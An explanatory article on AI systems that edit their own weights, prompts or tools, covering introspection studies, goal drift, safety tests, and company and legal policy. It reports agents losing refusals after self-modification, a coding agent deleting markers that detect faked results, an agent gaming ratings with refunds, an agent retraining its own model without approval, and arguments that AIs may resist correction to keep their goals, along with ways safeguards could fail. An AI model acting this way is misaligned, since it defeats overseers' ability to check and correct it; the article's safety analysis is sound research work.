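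They also doubt that a network could describe itself exactly, since its weights are numbers and small errors would build up from one round to the next. This objection seems weak, because computers store each weight with a fixed number of digits and a program can copy them exactly. A summary short enough to reason about would still have to be approximate.

Even a perfect description wouldn't be enough to determine which successors are better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide this for every possible successor. This limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle to proving a successor trustworthy. A program can still decide many particular cases, or it can judge each successor by its behavior over a limited time, as every practical system here does.

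### Improvement without self-knowledge

Evolution has produced better-adapted organisms for billions of years without any organism consulting its own genome. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection keeps the ones that do. Gradient descent uses slopes to choose changes that should reduce the error, but the model plays no part in calculating those slopes. The slopes also predict only the error on the current examples, so they couldn't be used to predict that the email filter would start blocking a friend.

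Zhang, Yuan and Zhang exclude blind change from their theorem. They compare such change to machines below von Neumann's threshold, which produce simpler offspring. The comparison holds only if nothing selects among the changes. In *Self-WSP*, random search with an acceptance test improved the small model at school mathematics as much as the model's own proposals did under the same conditions.

A system can therefore improve without a model of itself, but it may need many more tests. The loop in *Self-WSP* rejected most of the edits it tested, and an editor that could predict those failures would have skipped the tests. This saves little time when a test takes minutes, but a full-size test of a new architecture can take weeks. A good self-model would be most valuable for the parts that today's self-editing systems can't change because the tests would take too long.

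### What language models can report about themselves

If a language model could observe its own internal activity, it might be able to explain why it fails and where to edit. *Looking Inward* (2024) provided early evidence of such introspection. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information, but they struggled to predict behaviour that involved a long answer, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have inside knowledge of how they would act, though this skill did not transfer easily between tasks.

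Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a more direct method on Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the model's internal activity as it reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference represents "bread".
2. Add this pattern to the model's activity at one layer, and ask whether it detects an injected thought.
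3. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before it mentions the word, and then names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple bias towards "yes". But when Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

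Training strongly affects these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections. Removing an internal direction linked to refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The version of Gemma without post-training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. The two models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raised no false alarms in 80 control trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". A self-editing system with the same limitation would often detect a problem without being able to identify it.

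Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even detect injections. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its internal activity. Four open models often still reported an injection, although they were instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, not that someone has interfered with their activity. *Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests instead that, because prompts also change internal activity, a model may have access to the change but mistake its source.

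The highest hit rate comes from an easier task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and disturbed its activity on one of them. The model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. Guessing would give 11.1%. A simple classifier that read the model's activity scored 99.1%, and the same kind of classifier scored 37.2% on an untrained network. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model can find it without any general ability to inspect itself.

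These injection experiments concern a model's activity at one moment, whereas an editor has to work out which weights produce a behaviour. It may not need introspection to do that. Qwen3.5-27B found the damaged matrix in its copy by running code on the weights, and it could probably have done the same with an unrelated network. To test whether introspection helps, researchers could give the same editing job to the model being edited and to another equally capable model with the same tools, then compare their results.

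### Keeping goals through an edit

In a hand-written system, the goal can be a line of code. The Gödel machine's goal is a formula for expected reward, and anyone can compare the formula before and after a rewrite. In a language model, whatever works as a goal is a pattern across weights that also affect other behavior. Nobody can reliably locate that pattern in order to keep it fixed, so an edit meant to improve mathematics might change it. Developers can only observe how the edited model behaves in a small share of the situations it will encounter.

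Small changes can also add up even if each one passes the test. Suppose each edit alters the system's choices in a random 1% of situations, and the test rejects a successor only if it differs from its parent in more than 2%. Every edit passes, but after 50 edits about 39% of situations are affected (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Comparing each successor with the original would reveal the drift by the third edit, though it would also flag changes that people wanted.

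Experiments on this question have mostly dealt with written values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which six models revised their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model and remained through more than 100 changes. But these were the values the models stated, not how they behaved. With GPT-4o, a blind judge couldn't tell the changed versions from the ones before them, so that model's runs barely tested whether values last through change.

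*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found less stability. It gave coding agents different written values and let some agents revise theirs as they worked. The gap between the best and worst groups' average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. The starting values apparently lost much of their influence when agents could revise them, even though a written value is far easier to preserve than one in the weights.

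A system can also become harder to correct without any change to its goals. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that when a system changes how it learns or which edits it accepts, later corrections can have less effect even though the system still performs well. A test that accepts or rejects edits based only on performance would miss this.

The proof that a self-editing program can turn into any other program also applies to its safeguards. If the system can edit all of its code, it can rewrite any rule in that code, including the part that enforces the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a guaranteed safeguard must be stored where the system can't edit it. Their result shows that a system could remove its other safeguards, without showing that it would. A system with full access to its own code therefore can't have a guaranteed goal. Lenat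 faced the same choice with EURISKO and limited its access by protecting a small core.

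## What self-editing would mean for safety

Developers test a model on the assumption that people will keep using the version they tested. A system that edits itself breaks this assumption, even if every edit improves performance on the task it was meant for.

### Safety tests that expire

Before releasing a model, a company may test whether it helps with weapons, deceives its users or reveals private data. The results describe one set of weights inside one scaffold. After an edit to either, the old results hold only for behaviour the edit didn't change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out to firms running AI agents that a self-edited model is no longer the version that passed review.

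An edit can change more than its purpose suggests. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model repaired a damaged copy of itself using only mathematics problems in text. The repair also raised the copy's score at clicking the right element in a screenshot from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model. That side effect was welcome, but harm can spread in the same way. In Irregular's experiment, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned.

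Companies' retesting rules are suited to models that change a few times a year, but a self-editing system can produce a new version in hours. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

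Automated tests can keep up with that pace. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. A test with 3,000 random prompts would miss the problem about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Running such a test on all 80 agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take 240,000 prompts, which is affordable. But companies also rely on experts who spend days or weeks looking for ways around a model's safeguards, and those experts can't repeat that work every few hours.

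Testers may not have to run the full set of tests on every version of a self-editing system, because most versions never leave the laboratory. If a system tries 80 edits in a sealed environment and one goes into service, only that one needs the full set. This works as long as the candidates can't do any harm during testing and someone other than the system decides which version goes into service.

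### Refusals that weaken as agents learn

An agent can become less safe while it learns to do ordinary work better. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, meaning the sequence of steps they follow. Two of the experiments measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code:

| What the agent had changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After |
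|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, with strategies from three rounds of coding tasks | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Did what the request asked | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of coding exercises | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Did what the request asked | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three solutions and combined them into one answer, favouring the more detailed work. For a harmful request, that could mean choosing a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

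Changes to weights had a similar effect. Models that trained on tasks they had made up became less safe on every benchmark in the comparison, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. With one method, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Several of these models were base models, which haven't had the post-training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety training to lose than a commercial assistant.

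Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) objected in *SEABench* that this earlier work didn't show which failures the agents' own changes had caused. They gave each agent a twin that could not edit itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The editing agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools. Das and colleagues then switched editing off and gave both agents five safety tests.

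The editing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, while their twins completed 35.7%. But the editing agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, and the twins failed none. One editing agent, for instance, wrote a tool that hid private details only when somebody asked it to.

The zero is partly a product of the method, because an automatic search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the editing agent failed and its twin did not. Across all the task versions the search tried, the editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). This gap of 8 points is a fairer measure, but it may still be too large because the search was designed to find such gaps. Das and colleagues also used Kimi K2.5, one of the three models they tested, to judge the results. The experiment is good evidence that self-editing can cause safety failures, but not good evidence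 of how often it would cause them in ordinary use.

Simple remedies improved safety but did not fully restore it. Shao and colleagues told the agent with the coding memory to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught 90% of failures caused by changed instructions but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools, because in those cases the fault was in the tool's code and the agent's reasoning often looked harmless.

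"Value drift" is a misleading name for much of this, because the model's weights stayed the same in the memory and workflow experiments and in all of those in *SEABench*. Deleting the new notes or tools would have restored the original agent. None of these agents had to pass a safety test before keeping a change. Requiring such a test would probably preserve the refusals it covered, but it couldn't protect those that nobody had thought to include.

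### Passing the test instead of improving

A system that accepts edits to itself based on a test score will keep any edit that scores well, including one that cheats the test. EURISKO's rule H59 listed itself as the source of other rules' discoveries, and one Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers used to detect faked results.

A system can also learn to game a test without altering it. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent remembered its past conversations and their ratings. It behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings, and its behavior suddenly became much less safe.

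They also wrote 40 cases in which an action had earned good ratings in the past but was wrong for the current customer. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the bad action in more than 60% of these cases. In one, a medical assistant told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. No model chose the bad action without the memories. The cases were designed to elicit bad choices, so the percentage doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice.

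If a self-editing system finds a trick that raises its test score without making it better at the task, the next version will keep that trick. If that version also proposes the next edit, it may be better at finding such tricks than the version before it, and the higher scores would look like progress.

The usual response is to hide the test so that a self-editing system can't prepare for particular questions. That doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. For example, if customers rate an agent, edits that make it give more refunds can raise its ratings even if it has never seen the rating form.

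### Improvement faster than oversight

For Good's intelligence explosion to happen, each gain must speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. The total time for any number of doublings stays below 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so in this model capability passes every limit within four years. But if each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows.

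Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, but one year of faster progress at one company doesn't show how quickly the problems get harder. The small self-editing loops show no acceleration. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the first generation brought the largest gain and the fifth brought none.

Bottlenecks are a better argument against infinite growth than against losing control. They are steps of fixed length, such as training runs. If these take 3 of the 12 months in the first example, better research can shrink the other 9 towards zero, but a doubling will always take at least 3 months. This rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but it still permits four doublings a year, a factor of 16, which could be much too fast for people to check.

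Oversight is already slower than self-editing. METR worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks. At one agent every four hours, the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce about 460 agents in that time. METR was assessing a whole company, which is a far bigger job than checking one coding agent, but even a two-day review of each agent would fall behind.

A self-editing loop doesn't have to run at full speed. If each successor needs approval, reviewers set the pace. This would slow the loop down, and competing companies and countries will be tempted to shorten the delay. AI could speed up the reviews, but a reviewer built from the same model as the editor may miss the same faults.

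### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

So far, people have started nearly all self-editing. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would start it themselves, because a more capable system can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is. A chess program whose goal is to win has a reason to improve its own search, even if nobody has told it to value self-improvement. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a successor that aimed to lose would win fewer games.

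Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk published as *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he doubted that simple prohibitions would work. For example, a system that felt sick whenever it thought about changing its code might build another program to do the improved calculations. Omohundro called trying to stop self-improvement "a hopeless task" and recommended working on how self-improving systems behave.

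Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the reasoning behind AI drives to self-improve and to protect existing goals, but thinks the two conflict. People worry about building a more capable AI because they don't know how to give it their goals. An AI that builds a more capable successor has the same problem, so a system that wants to protect its goals has a reason not to improve itself.

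Copying the goal doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI gets credit for every paper clip it makes, and it gives its successor the same rule. The successor then gets credit for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel, and the successor is better at competing. Even if both get credit for the same total, the successor may still develop habits or subgoals during training that its parent did not intend. The parent can't count on reversing a bad change either, because a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, as Salib notes in a shorter version of the argument on the Alignment Forum.

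What an AI does would depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and passing its goals on to a successor. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it may go ahead without seeing the danger. If it recognises the risk but can't yet pass on its goals, it should wait. Salib thinks waiting is much more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to understand the danger, while even people find alignment hard. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about that level of intelligence, "at least if AIs have their way". He also cites game theory research to argue that AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can.

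There are several problems with this prediction:

- **Some improvements leave goals alone.** A program that runs twice as fast, or on twice as many processors, can keep exactly the same goal. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine was an improvement of this kind.
- **People may order the improvement.** Companies train new models for their own reasons, and a model's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse or sabotage the work.
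- **Careless systems would go first.** If some AIs hold back and others don't care whether their goals survive, the ones that don't care will produce the successors.

The evidence so far doesn't fit Salib's preferred order well. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model edited itself when researchers asked it to, and Irregular's agent retrained its own model without being asked. The Qwen model withdrew edits because their test results were poor, and nothing suggests that it did so to protect its goals. But these edits were small and the systems had no clear long-term goals to protect, so this evidence is a weak test of a theory about far more capable agents.

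Omohundro's argument applies to systems that pursue a goal consistently, so it may not apply to language models, which may behave differently from one prompt to the next. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument to neural networks. It says AIs might learn to edit their own "mess of weights" or design a more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand itself. Either way, it says, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, and not necessarily in ways that people would like.

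If Salib is right, that is only partly reassuring, because an AI that protects its goals by not editing itself has the same reason to resist its developers' attempts to correct it.

### Repairs, inspection and undo

Supporters of weight editing claim three main benefits for safety. The first is that a system could repair a fault without retraining. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model repaired a damaged copy of itself without using the original weights, and the values it wrote had no correlation with them. This could be useful where no clean copy exists. But there usually is one, and restoring it takes minutes and recovers all of the model's accuracy, whereas the repair recovered a little over half of it on text problems.

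Repairing a network may not require a language model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) tested fixed procedures on thirteen networks, the largest with 186 gigabytes of weights. The procedures corrected damaged weights and removed hidden triggers, and they were faster and more reliable than language-model editors with 8 billion and 27 billion weights that had the same tools. The comparison covered only known types of fault and left out the most capable closed models, which may still be better at diagnosing unknown faults. The same procedures could also weaken a model's safety filters, according to the paper.

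A second hope is that language models could audit other models. Hindustan Times reports that some observers of the MIT work hoped AI would help people look inside future models and catch misbehaviour early. This is still far off, as Astra failed to pick out a model that agrees with everything its user suggests when it had only the weights to go on. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* concludes that the model it tested relied on local arithmetic and prior expectations and did not trace how signals flow through the network. Edits that a language model writes may be easier to audit than edits that training produces. By looking at the weights, Skianis and Likas could find the pattern their editors had written, and they concluded that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy".

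The third claimed benefit is that edits are small and easy to undo. Zhang and Li store every accepted edit as a short program and a low-rank table of numbers, so a person can read it, run it again or remove it. This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves no readable account of what changed. But a reviewer can learn only how the edit was made from reading the program. If a line removes the direction separating wrong answers from right ones, the reviewer can't tell from it what else the network uses that direction for.

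Reactions to the early results differ mainly over what they will lead to. Fan and colleagues write that improving a model may come to take "a conversation rather than a training run". They present this as good news, though it would also make it easier for someone to remove a model's refusals. In *AI #193*, the newsletter writer thezvi listed the Astra experiments under recursive self-improvement, next to a warning from Anthropic about accelerating research. Fazl Barez, who told Hindustan Times that a full understanding of frontier models would bring "the happiest day of my life", doubts that the MIT results show a new kind of ability.

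The campaign group PauseAI has called since 2023 for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Weight-space programming would complicate such a halt, because a ban on large training runs would block new frontier models but not edits to existing ones that involve no training.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

Zhang and Li protected SelfWrite with a sandbox that has no network access, a hidden acceptance test, and limits on the rank and size of each edit. The hidden test consists entirely of mathematics problems, so an edit could stop the model from refusing any request and still pass. Later editors also learn which earlier edits scored well and how many problems each one fixed or broke. Over many generations, this could let them adapt to a test they have never seen. Replacing the hidden questions periodically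 would reduce this problem, and a separate set of safety questions would catch some of the changes that the mathematics problems miss.

Limiting the size of edits gives some protection. When Skianis and Likas edited a model with 7 billion weights, only the large edits damaged it. But a small edit can have a large effect on one behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing one direction can switch off most of a chat model's refusals. Such an edit has a rank of one, far below SelfWrite's limit of 64. Small edits can also add up, so the total change needs a limit as well. Five edits at SelfWrite's size limit of 10%, all in the same direction, would change a matrix by 61% of its original size (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

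*SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far the behaviour of each new version of a self-editing system has drifted from that of the first version. Developers would have to update this reference version whenever they changed the model on purpose, and each update would make any earlier drift part of the new standard.

Rollback works best when the operator saves a full copy of the model before each edit. SelfWrite rounds the weights after merging an edit, so subtracting the edit restores the original only approximately. Removing an early edit while keeping later ones is riskier, because the later ones were designed for a model that contained it and nobody will have tested the resulting model. Rollback also can't undo what the model has already done, such as revealing a password or making a payment.

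The last safeguard is human approval. Fan and colleagues say that when a model produces a new version of itself, the new version should be evaluated "for safety as well as for the task" and a person should confirm it before use, The Rio Times reports. The newspaper adds that their paper measures only accuracy and whether answers finish. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify the model and whether the resulting model may go into service. Its agent had permission to use the training tools and to deploy software, but nobody had approved the combination.

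A person who approves an edit can't tell from the weights what it will do, so they have to rely on test results. Approval therefore adds little if the tests are poor or if the person has to approve dozens of versions a day. It does make someone responsible for the decision, and it prevents a system from replacing itself unnoticed, as long as the system can't edit the approval step.

### What policies and laws say

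Company policies mostly deal with the pace of AI research and contain much less about models that change their own weights. Anthropic's threshold, for example, concerns research that AI has dramatically accelerated. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended stock market filing, quoted by thezvi, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In a filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

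The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes AI self-improvement one of three risk categories the company tracks. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold for a model that can fully automate, at a competitive cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

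An agent like Irregular's could retrain itself every week without coming near any of these thresholds, because they are designed for runaway progress, not for a routine repair that removes a refusal.

The introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model. The code lists self-improvement as one way this could happen. These developers must also update their safety report if further training or new tools materially change what the model can do.

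For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", once its rules for these systems take effect. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A provider could describe how a system edits itself but would struggle to describe edits the system has not yet generated, so it is unclear how much self-editing the exemption would allow.

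A different rule covers companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses a tiny fraction of that, and weight-space programming uses no training. The rule keeps small businesses from facing the same duties as a frontier developer, but it measures computing power, and the edits to the small Qwen model show that a change can have a large effect while using very little.

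The strictest wording on self-editing comes from a group of scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit applies to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The agreement has no legal force.

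The AI companies' present practice stays within that line, since people approve and assist with each new model. The self-editing experiments of November 2026 also stay within it, since researchers set them up and supervised them. Irregular's agent is a harder case, because its operators had given it the tools but had not approved their use on the model. The statement also covers what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. By that standard, a company crosses the line as soon as it gives a capable agent access to its own weights, a training program and the means to deploy a new version.
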